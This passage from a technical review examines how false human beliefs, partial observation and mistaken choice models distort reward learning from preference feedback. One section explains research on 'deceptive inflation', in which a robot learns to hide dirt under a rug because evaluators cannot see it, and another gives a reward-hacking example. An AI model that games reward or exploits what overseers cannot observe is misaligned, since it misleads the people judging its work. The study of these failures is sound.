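| Soft Actor-Critic | changed lane at once | 5.0 (2.3) | 11.9 |

The car trained on preferences alone came dangerously close to the car in front. Explicable policy search avoided this. Its return was about 8% lower than Soft Actor-Critic's, but its rating was 2.6 points higher.

A one-way analysis of variance, which tests whether several averages differ, gave $p = 0.037$. This test would be appropriate if the 33 ratings came from 33 different people, but 11 people each rated all three cars. The right test would compare each person's ratings of the three cars. If some people give higher marks than others, that test would probably be more sensitive, so the error may well have made the evidence look weaker than it is. The published averages are not enough to tell.

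The test also doesn't show which averages differ. If we again treat the ratings as independent, a t-test on the published figures gives a $p$-value of about 0.02 for explicable policy search against Soft Actor-Critic and about 0.10 against preferences alone, before any correction for multiple comparisons. With 11 raters, the advantage over preferences alone could easily be due to chance.

Gong and Zhang describe the highest-rated car as the most preferable, so the ratings seem to measure liking more than expectedness. They take Soft Actor-Critic's low rating as further evidence of mistaken beliefs, because the participants' importance ratings should have favoured its immediate lane change. A simpler explanation is that the four features don't include smoothness and the raters were not the people who had supplied the weights. Even someone who understood sleet perfectly might prefer a car that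 brakes a little before changing lane.

### Would stronger baselines change the result?

Later work has tried the missing baseline, a task reward plus a weighted reward learned from people. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected answers to 350 comparisons of off-road navigation, with reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". With $\lambda = 0.2$, the robot reached its goal without a collision in 77.5% of runs, against 67.5% with the task reward alone. People said which path they preferred, not which they expected, so the study tests the combined reward but not explicability.

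The results depended heavily on how the learned reward was fitted. When Nayak and colleagues used only the standard penalty for wrong predictions, success was 65.0% at the same $\lambda$, no better than without human feedback. Three annotators, who did not know which method had produced which path, chose this version's paths in only 23% of comparisons. Because comparisons don't determine the reward at each step, Nayak and colleagues added a penalty for large or abruptly changing rewards. This raised success to 81.7%, and the annotators chose the new version's paths in 82% of comparisons. A baseline that only adds an ordinary preference reward to $r_R$ might therefore do poorly, and explicable policy search might do better with a more careful fit.

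Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, combine the two sources differently. They start with a prior reward, such as a designer's best guess, and learn a correction $g$:

$$\hat{r}(s,a) = r_R(s,a) + g(s,a)$$

This resembles explicable policy search with $\lambda = 1$, but the fitting is different. Explicable policy search fits $u_H$ alone to people's choices and then adds it to $r_R$. A residual reward model fits the sum $r_R + g$ to those choices, so $g$ has to cancel $r_R$ wherever $r_R$ conflicts with them.

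Suppose $r_R$ is 0.5 higher for changing lane than for braking, and 80% of people choose the braking clip. Under the choice formula, 80% corresponds to a difference of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ in favour of braking. In explicable policy search, this is the difference in $u_H$, which is weighted by $\lambda$, so the car brakes only if $1.39\lambda > 0.5$, or $\lambda > 0.36$. In a residual reward model, the 1.39 is the difference in the sum of $r_R$ and the correction, so the correction must favour braking by 1.89 to offset the 0.5. The car therefore brakes, and the designer has no $\lambda$ to adjust to prevent it.

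The method works well as a way to save feedback. Cao and colleagues tested it on eight simulated tasks, with ten training runs per task, and it consistently learned faster than PEBBLE, which learns from preferences alone. On a physical arm that had to pick up a block and carry it to a target, policies trained in simulation for 800,000 steps succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 0% for PEBBLE. The residual model even reached 100% success in simulation when the researchers reversed the sign of the prior reward. This ability to override the prior is impressive when the feedback is right, but it also means that mistaken feedback can override a designer's correct prior.

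In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) later found weaknesses in residual reward models even with correct feedback. They used four simulations in which the designer's reward leads to clearly bad behaviour. In one, a reward for average speed makes self-driving cars block a motorway entrance so that nobody can merge. Like residual reward models, their method learns a correction to the designer's reward, but it uses comparisons with a second, reference policy. It mainly lowers the reward for behaviour that the designer's reward overrated. With three training runs per method, it matched or beat residual reward models and preference-only learning in all four simulations.

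These methods would be harder to beat than the baselines of 2022, at least on task reward. The method in *Aligning Human Preferences with Baseline Objectives in Reinforcement Learning*, by Marta, Holk and colleagues, may be the closest in design to explicable policy search. It uses human preferences alongside an existing reward. Cao and colleagues describe it as treating the two as competing objectives with hand-tuned weights, much as explicable policy search does. *OHP-RL* (2026) still lists reconciling preference comparisons with the task reward as a key challenge in robotics.

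Neither correction method was tested on people with false beliefs like those in the sleet study. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues generated all their answers from the true reward. Cao and colleagues did so in most of their tests, but they also had five volunteers label 400 comparisons, with each clip's cumulative reward shown as a guide. In another test, they made 10% of the answers wrong. Success on a button-pressing task fell to 16% for the preference-only baseline but stayed at 98.8% with a hand-written prior. With 15% wrong answers, even the residual model succeeded only 46% of the time. False beliefs are harder to handle than scattered errors because they push many answers in the same direction. If 12 out of 14 people overestimate the brakes, asking more people will only make the learner more confident that braking is right.

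## How do mistaken beliefs about a robot distort human feedback?

Scattered mistakes in people's answers do limited harm. Suppose 80% of people would choose the first of two clips, but one answer in ten picks the other clip by accident. The first clip then wins 74% of the time ($0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1$), so the right clip is still ahead. The fitted difference between the clips shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05, but a program that allows for the slips can recover the 80%. A false belief about the robot, by contrast, can put the wrong clip ahead no matter how many people answer.

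Tests with imperfect feedback don't always cover mistaken beliefs. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) simulates users who choose at random, flip their answers or give too much weight to the end of a clip, but not users who have false beliefs about the robot.

Human feedback can be systematically biased for several reasons. People can be wrong about the robot's dynamics, or judge its abilities by its appearance or past performance. They may see only part of what it did, or choose by a different rule from the one the learner assumes.

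### An icy route

Suppose a person scores a route by subtracting one point for each minute it takes and 20 times the chance that the robot falls. The icy route takes 4 minutes and has a 0.02 chance of a fall, but the person believes the chance is 0.5. The road takes 9 minutes and has no risk of a fall.

| | Icy route | Road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value with the true risk | $-4 - 20 \times 0.02 = -4.4$ | $-9$ |
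| Value with the believed risk | $-4 - 20 \times 0.5 = -14$ | $-9$ |

The person picks the road. A learner that assumes the person knows the true risk must infer a fall penalty $k$ such that $4 + 0.02k > 9$, so $k$ must be above 250. The robot would then accept a 25-minute detour to avoid a 10% risk of falling, while the person would accept a detour of only 2 minutes.

The error is even larger with the choice formula. The believed values differ by 5, so 99.3% of people with this belief choose the road. The best-fitting penalty is then 500, which is 20 times the ratio of the believed risk to the true risk. More answers would make the estimate more precise, but it would stay at 500.

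The opposite belief makes the robot reckless. If people thought the ice carried no risk when the true risk was 0.3, the best-fitting penalty would be 0, and the robot would ignore falls.

### When does a small bias stay small?

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how much such errors affect the reward a program infers from demonstrations. The program assumes a model of how people act under each possible reward, then selects the reward that makes their actions most probable. Hong and colleagues measured the error in this model by the KL divergence between people's real policy and the assumed one.

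Hong and colleagues first show that when actions are continuous, a tiny error in the model of the person can cause a huge error in the inferred reward, even if the data contain only the person's most likely actions. The proof uses a hypothetical person who strongly favours actions within a minute range of those in the data, but only under one particular reward. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely in practice.

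With a further assumption, they prove that the expected error in the reward parameters $\theta$ is limited:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde{\theta} - \theta^{*}\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{*} \,\|\, \tilde{\pi})\big]$$

Here $\theta^{*}$ and $\pi^{*}$ are the true parameters and policy, and $\tilde{\theta}$ and $\tilde{\pi}$ are the inferred parameters and assumed policy. The assumption is that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameter, curves downwards by at least $c$ everywhere. Roughly, once an action starts to become less likely as the parameter rises, it can't become more likely again. Hong and colleagues found that this can fail even in a 3 × 3 grid, in a case where moving up is best for low and high values of the parameter but not for those in between.

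The constant $c$ matters as much as the size of the bias. Suppose people overestimate the risk on the ice by 0.1. The inferred penalty is then 25 instead of 20 if the true risk is 0.4, but 120 if the true risk is 0.02. When a fall is unlikely, the penalty has little effect on the choices the learner predicts, so it takes a large change in the penalty to explain a small change in people's choices. For choices that are equally close, the curvature is proportional to the square of the true risk, so it is 400 times smaller at a risk of 0.02 than at 0.4.

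For false beliefs about dynamics, Hong and colleagues also prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{*} \,\|\, \tilde{\pi})\big] \le \frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward, and $\Delta_P$ the largest total difference between the believed and assumed probabilities of the next state. Halving the false belief halves this limit, but the limit is very loose. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and $\gamma = 0.98$, as in their grid simulations, the factor in front of $\Delta_P$ is 75,000.

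The experiments give a better idea of the typical size of the reward error. In three grids, the simulated person underestimated how often a move would go in the wrong direction. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the simulated person misjudged the engines. The reward error grew less than proportionally with the error in the model of the person.

Ten real people also played Lunar Lander. They didn't allow properly for gravity and tended to crash before reaching a landing pad off to one side. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate them, used it as the true human policy, and gradually mixed it into the model that the learner assumed. The reward error fell as the imitation policy's share increased. The error had to be small at the end, because the assumed model was then identical to the policy that produced the data, so the useful finding is that there was no sudden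 jump along the way.

### Judging a robot by its looks and its record

People form beliefs about a robot before it does anything. According to *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026), they infer its abilities from its appearance quickly and largely automatically, and seeing fictional robots raises their expectations of real ones. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) adds that people revise these beliefs as they interact with the robot, so their early feedback may be biased differently from their later feedback.

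There is little direct evidence that a robot's looks change the feedback people give it. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, had 14 people press keys to praise or criticise recordings of a robot moving a soft toy. The robot had a cute face in one condition and a plain face in the other. On average, people gave the cute robot 2.65 positive responses for each negative response, and the plain robot 1.71. The one-sided $p$-value was 0.061, so the difference may be chance. Even if it is real, people may have been kinder to the cute robot without thinking it more capable. Too much praise is a problem either way, because a robot that can earn praise by repeating a loop of actions may never finish its task.

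The evidence on a robot's track record is stronger. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a real robot arm while it put 64 coloured shapes into matching holes. They could push the arm towards the right hole whenever they thought it would fail. Without help, the better robot would have succeeded in 75% of the trials and the weaker one in 25%.

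People failed to correct 2.8% of the better robot's failures and 11.3% of the weaker robot's, although Wang and colleagues had predicted that people would trust the better robot too much and miss its mistakes. People also interrupted 9.8% of the better robot's successful movements, compared with 2.0% of the weaker robot's. The researchers suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. The weaker robot needed three times as many corrections, which could have tired participants, but tiredness is a less likely explanation because they missed more corrections in the first half of the experiment than in the second.

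This matters for a program that treats the absence of a correction as approval. Wang and colleagues report that 4.1% of the weaker robot's uncorrected movements were failures, against 7.1% of the better robot's, and advise trusting silence less when the robot is good. Those figures are incompatible with their other published rates, which imply about 26% and 1%, so the program should probably trust silence more when the robot is good.

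People's beliefs about what the robot will do next can also affect their choice between two clips. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. Someone who believes the car will drive perfectly prefers the cliff road, but a car that learns from this preference and drives imperfectly may drive off the cliff.

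Dandekar and colleagues prove that if a person misjudges the value of one action in one state by $\delta$, the trained policy loses at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ in expected return. With $\gamma = 0.9$, that is $10\delta$. The proof assumes that people compare single steps and always answer according to their beliefs, and that the trained policy matches every answer. It also assumes that the policy has a separate entry for each state, whereas in a neural network a wrong answer about one state can change behaviour in others. The published extension to several errors uses only the largest $\delta$, which understates the possible loss. If a person overrates one action by $\delta$ and underrates the alternative by $\delta$, the comparison is off by $2\delta$ and the loss can be twice the published bound.

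They then simulated a grid with cliffs, where the robot made some of its moves at random and the person might be wrong about how many. The average returns after training were:

| Random moves the person assumes | Robot makes none | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

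The correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. Underestimating the robot reduced its return more than overestimating it here, although Dandekar and colleagues stress the danger of overestimation. A perfect robot's return fell by more than half when the person assumed it moved at random 10% of the time, whereas the return of a robot that moved at random half the time fell by only 1.09 when the person assumed it was perfect.

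Their study with people used videos of a simulated car. One group first saw it drive well, another saw it crash, and a third saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. The analysis covered 138 people, 46 in each group, and included only answers given with extreme confidence. People who had seen the crash chose caution more than those who had seen good driving ($p = 0.015$). Beliefs about the car therefore seem to change people's choices, but the effect of a single video was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video.

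### Seeing only part of the behaviour

A person who sees only part of what a robot did has to guess the rest. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, assume that people value a clip by averaging over everything that might have happened, weighted by how likely they think each possibility is. If the same behaviour always produces the same view, ordinary preference learning with unlimited comparisons favours the policy that looks best to these people, which may not be the best policy.

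Suppose a robot can clean the floor, which is worth 10, or sweep the dirt under a rug, which is worth −5. The floor looks tidy in both cases. A person who is 90% sure that a tidy floor is clean values either result at $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 5 = 8.5$. If hiding the dirt saves even a little time, the robot learns to hide it. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation.

Suspicion causes a different fault, which Lang and colleagues call overjustification. If the person is only 50% sure that the robot cleaned, a tidy floor looks worth 2.5. Suppose the robot can lift the rug to prove that it cleaned, which lowers the reward by 3. Cleaning and then lifting the rug looks worth 7, so the robot learns to lift the rug every time, although cleaning alone is worth 10. Lang and colleagues prove that the policy that looks best must show at least one of these two faults if it isn't optimal and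 the optimal policy doesn't look best.

Knowing what the person believes is not always enough to correct the error. Even if the program is given the 90% figure, comparisons of tidy floors reveal only the average of 8.5. Values of 8 for cleaning and 13 for hiding the dirt fit just as well as 10 and −5, but make hiding the better choice. Comparisons identify the correct values only if they rule out every such alternative. In that case, Lang and colleagues prove that a sufficiently small error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the values. The constant of proportionality can be large if some wrong set of values almost fits the comparisons.

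Automated judges of robot videos have a similar weakness. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) found that hiding the decisive camera view lowered the accuracy of nearly every system tested. When no view showed the task, most systems that received pairs still reported progress, and none could answer that the evidence was insufficient.

### Choosing by a different rule

People with accurate beliefs can still mislead a program that assumes the wrong rule for how they choose. Knox and colleagues, who argue that people choose by regret, collected 1,812 choices from 50 people about a delivery van on a grid. They taught participants the task and removed those who did not understand it, so false beliefs should have played little part. The regret formula typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for summed rewards and 50% for guessing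 (average logarithmic penalties of 0.57, 0.62 and 0.69).

The wrong formula, summed reward, did the most harm when data were scarce. With about 180 choices or more, both formulas always produced near-optimal policies, but with 18 to 90, the regret formula did so more often. However, Knox and colleagues had added clips specifically to help the summed-reward formula, and without them its policies did worse than random movement.

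More data can't always make up for the wrong rule. In one proof, a gamble has equal chances of a win and a loss of 10, and the safe alternative is worth 0. The gamble is worth taking if the win is worth 11, but not if it is worth 9. People who always choose the clip with the better outcome give the same answers in both cases, ranking the win above safety and safety above the loss. Some randomness in their answers would help, because the share of people who choose a clip would then show how much better they think it is.

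Simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) suggest that wrong assumptions about how a person is irrational harm learning more than the irrationality itself. One simulated person looked only a few steps ahead and walked to a small reward without noticing a larger one further away. A learner that assumed the person could see both inferred that the small reward was nearly as good as the large one.

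A choice that departs from the expected rule may still be informative. In *RoboArena* (2025), people compared policies on real robots and estimated how far each had succeeded. Their preferences disagreed with their estimates in 11% of comparisons. One evaluator gave the same score to two failed attempts to put a cloth on a screwdriver, but preferred the one that left the cloth near another object on the table. A program that treated this preference as an error would lose information about what the evaluator wanted.

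### When a biased answer is correct data

In the icy-route example, the person's choice of the road is misleading evidence about their wishes, because it makes a penalty of 20 look like 500. To recover the 20, a program has to estimate the person's beliefs too, as Gong and Zhang tried to do in 2020. But the same choice is accurate evidence about the person's expectations, since someone who thinks the robot has a 50% chance of falling expects a sensible robot to take the road. If the program replaced the person's estimate of the risk with the true one, it would wrongly predict that they expect the icy route, and the robot would surprise them. The answers about braking on sleet were also accurate evidence of what people expected, even though the brakes could not do it.

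Expectation data can still contain errors. People can press the wrong key, or report what they want the robot to do instead of what they expect. They may also misunderstand what happened in the clip, which is different from having a false belief about the robot. The person with the tidy floor may expect the robot to clean and choose a clip in which it secretly hid the dirt. That answer shows that the person expects a tidy floor, but not that they expect the robot to hide dirt.

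New information can also change what a person expects without changing what they want. If the person learns that the true risk on the ice is 0.02, they will expect the robot to take the icy route, though their penalty for a fall is still 20. A surrogate reward fitted to their old answers would send the robot down the slower road, which would now surprise them.

Whether researchers should correct people's beliefs about a robot before asking for feedback depends on what the robot is meant to learn. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing people representative recordings of the robot's current behaviour, which should make their answers better evidence of what they want. But if the robot has to meet expectations, the recordings help only if the people who will later watch it have seen something similar. Otherwise the robot learns what well-informed observers expect and may still puzzle everyone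 else.

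## Can a learner separate what people want from what they wrongly believe?

In the icy-route example, a person with a fall penalty of 20 who believes the risk of falling is 0.5 makes the same choice as a person with a penalty of 500 who knows the risk is 0.02. Only the product of penalty and risk affects the choice, and it is 10 in both cases. A robot that has to learn what people want must distinguish the two cases, although explicable policy search doesn't need to.

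In *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, Gong and Zhang (2020) tried to infer both the reward and people's beliefs from their ratings of a robot, using a method called generalized reward learning (GeReL). One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck on hardwood. An owner who doesn't know this gives it a low rating for skipping the living room. A learner that assumes the owner does know would conclude that the owner wants the robot in there even if it gets stuck.

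### How GeReL interprets a rating

GeReL assumes that a person first works out which policy $\pi_H$ they expect, given their reward $r_H$ and the dynamics $T_H$ they believe in. Like explicable policy search, it treats people as noisily rational, so the policy is a softmax. The person then rates the robot by how well its actions fit this policy. If the robot took actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ in states $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and the top rating is $g_{\max}$, the predicted rating is

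$$\hat{g} = g_{\max} \Big( \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_H(a_i \mid s_i) \Big)^{1/n}$$

The predicted rating is the top rating times the geometric mean of the actions' probabilities, so a single unlikely action lowers it a lot. If the top rating is 10 and the robot's three actions had probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the predicted rating is 4.3, whereas an ordinary average would give 6.3. GeReL allows for noise by assuming that actual ratings follow a normal distribution around the prediction.

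The formula has no term for what happens after an action. If the person expects a robot to take an umbrella, taking it scores the same whether or not the robot then spills the coffee it is carrying.

GeReL also needs priors, which specify how plausible each reward and belief is before any ratings. The reward is a weighted sum of features that the designer chooses, and the weights have a normal prior. For each action in each state, the person's belief is a set of probabilities for the next state. Each set has a Dirichlet prior, a standard choice for probabilities that must add up to 1. A 7 × 7 grid with four actions has 196 of these sets to learn.

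Bayes' rule defines the probability of each combination of weights and beliefs given the ratings, but computing it exactly is intractable. GeReL therefore uses variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution as closely as possible to the exact one. It draws sample weights and beliefs from its current distribution, works out the policy each sample implies, and predicts the ratings. It then shifts the distribution towards the samples that predicted the ratings well, while the priors discourage implausible values.

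The simpler distribution treats weights and beliefs as independent to keep the calculation manageable. In the icy-route example they are closely linked, since a higher penalty must go with a lower believed risk. The simpler distribution can't represent "either a penalty of 20 with a believed risk of 0.5, or a penalty of 500 with a believed risk of 0.02". It tends to settle near one combination and make the answer look more certain than it is.

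### A grid with reversed controls

Gong and Zhang first tested GeReL with simulated people on a 7 × 7 grid. One corner attracted the person with a weight of 5 and another repelled them with a weight of −5, with both effects stronger in nearby cells. In one setting, the simulated person believed that "up" moved the robot down and "down" moved it up. In the other, which Gong and Zhang call "rotated", the person believed that "up" moved the robot left, "down" moved it right, "left" moved it up and "right" moved it down.

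Two of the three comparison methods assumed that the person knew the real dynamics: GeReL with the beliefs fixed at the truth, and maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. The third was a variant of SERD, an earlier method for estimating rewards and dynamics together. The table gives the error in the reward and in the believed dynamics, and the KL divergence between the inferred expected policy and the true one.

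| Method | Reward, reversed | Belief, reversed | Policy, reversed | Reward, rotated | Belief, rotated | Policy, rotated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GeReL | 12.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 12.61 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| SERD variant | 16.43 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 17.62 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| GeReL, beliefs fixed | 26.72 | 0.56 | 1.46 | 23.96 | 0.91 | 1.43 |
| Maximum entropy | 23.32 | 0.56 | 1.68 | 28.02 | 0.91 | 1.55 |

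With reversed controls, the two methods that assumed correct beliefs learned the opposite of the true preferences. Suppose the person wants the robot at the bottom of the grid. Because they think "up" moves it down, they give "up" high ratings. A learner that interprets those ratings using the true controls infers that they want the robot at the top.

Learning the beliefs cut GeReL's reward error by 54% in this setting, but the remaining error was large. The error in the expected policy fell by 92%. The larger drop in policy error makes sense because in GeReL's formula the ratings depend directly on the expected policy, and several rewards can produce the same policy.

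The SERD variant also found the right direction. Gong and Zhang attribute its larger errors to the way it calculates values, which smooths out differences between rewards. The simulated people also rated the robot using GeReL's own formula, which probably disadvantaged the SERD variant because it makes different assumptions about planning. The test shows that GeReL can work if people rate robots the way it assumes.

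### Coffee in the rain

The study with real people used pictures of a robot that buys coffee and takes it to someone's office. In the rain, the robot can get wet or use an umbrella, but holding an umbrella makes it more likely to spill the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and the other a wheeled one, and both rated the same seven demonstrations (eight, according to Gong's dissertation). The researchers recruited 20 people online for each group and kept 12, after removing those who answered in under three minutes or failed to give the lowest rating to a robot acting at random.

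Before the demonstrations, participants answered two questions on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Question | Wheeled robot | Humanoid | $p$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How much more likely is a spill when the robot uses an umbrella? | 2.92 | 3.58 | 0.047 |
| How much do you care about the robot getting wet? | 2.83 | 3.67 | 0.027 |

People said the humanoid was more likely to spill than the wheeled robot, although the researchers had set its risk lower. They also said they cared more about keeping the humanoid dry. GeReL inferred both this belief and this preference from the ratings. When the beliefs it attributed to people were fixed at the true risks, it inferred instead that they cared more about keeping the wheeled robot dry.

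This is encouraging but weak evidence. GeReL had to get two directions right, which random guessing would do one time in four, and Gong and Zhang report no significance test for the inferred values. The differences in the answers are also uncertain, because neither meets the threshold of $p < 0.025$ that a simple correction for two comparisons would require. The "true" risks were settings in an imaginary world, so participants had no way of knowing them.

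The study takes people's own reports as the truth about their preferences, but these reports may partly reflect beliefs. Someone might mind a robot getting wet only because they think water will damage it. In the dissertation, Gong uses a very similar case as an example of a false belief, in which a user wants a waterproof delivery robot to stay under cover because they think the rain could harm it. The designer's choice of reward features helps determine how a learner classifies this worry. It counts as a preference if the reward has a feature for wetness, but as a belief about what rain does if the reward has a feature for damage instead.

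### Why many answers fit the same ratings

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a learner cannot determine a person's reward from their policy, even if it knows that policy and the real dynamics perfectly. They divide the person into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into a policy and includes the person's biases and false beliefs. Every possible reward fits the observed policy, because the planner could be one that ignores the reward and always produces that policy. Someone who wants to stay dry and plans sensibly also acts exactly like someone who wants to get wet and always plans against their own wishes.

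Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. A program that describes a sensible person needs only a small addition to reverse both the reward and the planner, so the reversed description is about as simple as the original. Some absurd explanations, such as that the person wants nothing and just follows the policy, are among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they plan, which it cannot get from observing them.

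Gong and Zhang reply that the proof applies only when the decision process is unknown. GeReL fixes that process by assuming that people expect roughly the best policy given their beliefs. This excludes people who ignore their wishes or plan against them, but it doesn't restrict what people believe, and a false belief can have the same effect as planning against one's wishes. Suppose a robot can press one of two buttons, and a person thinks it should press the right-hand one. They may know what the buttons do and want the right-hand button's result, or they may have the buttons mixed up and want the left-hand button's result. The decision process and the ratings are the same in both cases.

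The problem also extends to tasks with many steps. Suppose the reward is higher in some states than in others, and the person believes that their favoured action in each state always leads to the best state, while every other action has some risk of leading to the worst state and otherwise leads to the best. Their favoured action is then optimal in every state, whatever the reward is. The believed risks can also reproduce how strongly they favour it. If the rewards of the best and worst states differ by 10 and $\gamma = 0.9$, a believed risk of 15% makes an action about a quarter as likely as the favoured one. If the reward's range is too small to reproduce the preference, the reward can be multiplied by a large enough constant.

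Under GeReL's formula, even unlimited, noise-free ratings would reveal only the expected policy, which almost any reward could explain if beliefs were unrestricted. The reply to Armstrong and Mindermann therefore depends on restricting what people might believe. Gong and Zhang concede that several solutions still fit, and that having to learn the dynamics makes this worse. They point out that their normal distribution favours some solutions, but that doesn't make those solutions correct. In the grid test, the priors or the starting point of the search must have helped GeReL find the right answer, but the published experiments do not vary either one.

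A natural restriction is to assume people's beliefs are close to the truth. Gong's dissertation does this in PrefBias, a later method that learns from comparisons and handles continuous movement. PrefBias first learns the robot's real dynamics, then uses them as the prior for the person's beliefs. In five simulated tasks with simulated people, it achieved higher returns than PEBBLE, which learns from comparisons without modelling beliefs, and returns comparable to those of Soft Actor-Critic trained on the true reward. The prior should help with small misunderstandings, but if someone has the two buttons mixed up, it favours the wrong explanation.

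PrefBias assumes that people prefer clips with high rewards and with outcomes they thought likely. Suppose a clip shows the robot crossing ice safely, and the person thought it had a 50% chance of doing so. That belief lowers the clip's score by 0.69, the same as if the person had been certain of a safe crossing but given it 0.69 less reward. A clip of a fall could distinguish these explanations, because the believed probabilities of a fall and a safe crossing must add up to 1, but a robot that never falls can't provide one.

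### Starting with known rewards

A learner can separate rewards from beliefs by first learning people's beliefs in tasks where the reward is known. If researchers tell someone that a fall loses 20 points, and the penalty multiplied by the believed risk is 10, then the person believes the risk of falling is 0.5. The learner can then use that risk to infer the rewards in other tasks.

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) develops this approach for people who control a machine themselves. The program searches for beliefs about how the machine responds that would make the person's actions nearly optimal. A single task isn't enough, because a belief that every action leads straight to the target would explain any behaviour. Using several tasks with different targets rules this out, since the same belief has to explain the person's actions in all of them. The program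 can also assume that the person expects each action to have the effect that some action really has, which would suit someone who has "up" and "down" reversed.

In a simulated grid, a standard method used the learned beliefs to recover accurate rewards from misguided demonstrations. A variant of SERD that estimated beliefs and rewards together did better than random but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Reddy and colleagues report that their own program can in principle learn beliefs without known rewards, but that this was usually too difficult in practice.

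They also had 12 people play Lunar Lander with nine different landing sites. The program inferred that people played as if the game ran more slowly than it did. It used this inferred belief to work out where players were trying to go, then chose the action that would actually take them there. Players succeeded significantly more often with this help. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

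The inferred beliefs were therefore useful, but this doesn't prove that they were accurate. The help also made the lander 30% slower on average, which could have made the game easier regardless of what people believed. Reddy and colleagues inferred unknown rewards only in simulation. To use their approach with a household robot, researchers would need tasks in which people actually pursue the stated reward, and people would have to hold the same beliefs in the other tasks.

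### Comparing outcomes

Another solution is to show people what happened, so that they don't have to predict it. Suppose one clip shows the robot taking the icy route for 4 minutes, falling once and then arriving. The other shows it taking a safe route for 24 minutes. Both clips are worth −24 to a person with a fall penalty of 20, so that person should choose each about half the time. The person's beliefs about the risk of falling don't affect the choice, because the clips show whether the robot fell.

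Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, extend this idea to clips that stop before the task is finished. They assume that people add up the rewards they see in a clip and then add a value for what they expect to happen next:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_H(s_t, a_t) + V_H(s_n)$$

The last term, $V_H(s_n)$, is the person's estimate of the future from the clip's final state, and it may be badly wrong. The learner fits $r_H$ and $V_H$ separately, so false beliefs about the future can go into $V_H$ without distorting $r_H$. In chess, for example, someone may prefer a clip in which their side captures the queen, even though they only want to win. The model can treat the resulting position as promising without treating the capture as a goal. If both clips end in the same state, the future values cancel and the choice depends only on the rewards shown.

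Marklund and Van Roy prove that a reward fitted in this way ranks possible futures as the person would. The proof assumes that the person has a consistent picture of how the future unfolds, but not that the picture is correct. They then simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5 × 5 grid. One wrongly believed the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. The program recovered the same reward from both, although they made different choices.

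The learner needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. At five seconds per comparison, that would take a person about 21 hours. This test deliberately excluded pairs that ended in the same state. Learning was faster with only the excluded pairs, especially when people's expectations about the future strongly influenced their choices.

The method also depends on how people judge a clip. If they choose by regret, as Knox and colleagues argue, they compare each action with the one they thought best. In the icy-route example, the person values the road at −9 and the icy route at −14 in advance, so the regret for choosing the ice is 5, whether or not the robot then falls. The regret for the 24-minute route is 15, so the person would prefer the icy clip by 10. A learner that counts only visible outcomes would then infer a fall penalty of 10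 instead of 20. Marklund and Van Roy show that when people choose by regret and have false beliefs, none of the three choice models they compare is sure to recover the right goals.

Like regret, GeReL's formula compares the robot's actions with what the person thought the robot should do. Marklund and Van Roy suggest testing whether a score based on outcomes would explain people's ratings better. If it did, the ratings would contain information about rewards that GeReL's formula leaves out.

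### Supplying the beliefs

If the learner already knows what people believe, it has to infer only the reward, but it can still lack the examples it needs. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work out when people's feedback is sufficient to infer the reward. They assume that people judge behaviour by its features. Each feature has a true strength, a strength the person believes it has, and a value to the person. The person's evaluation is the sum, over all features, of each feature's value multiplied by its believed strength.

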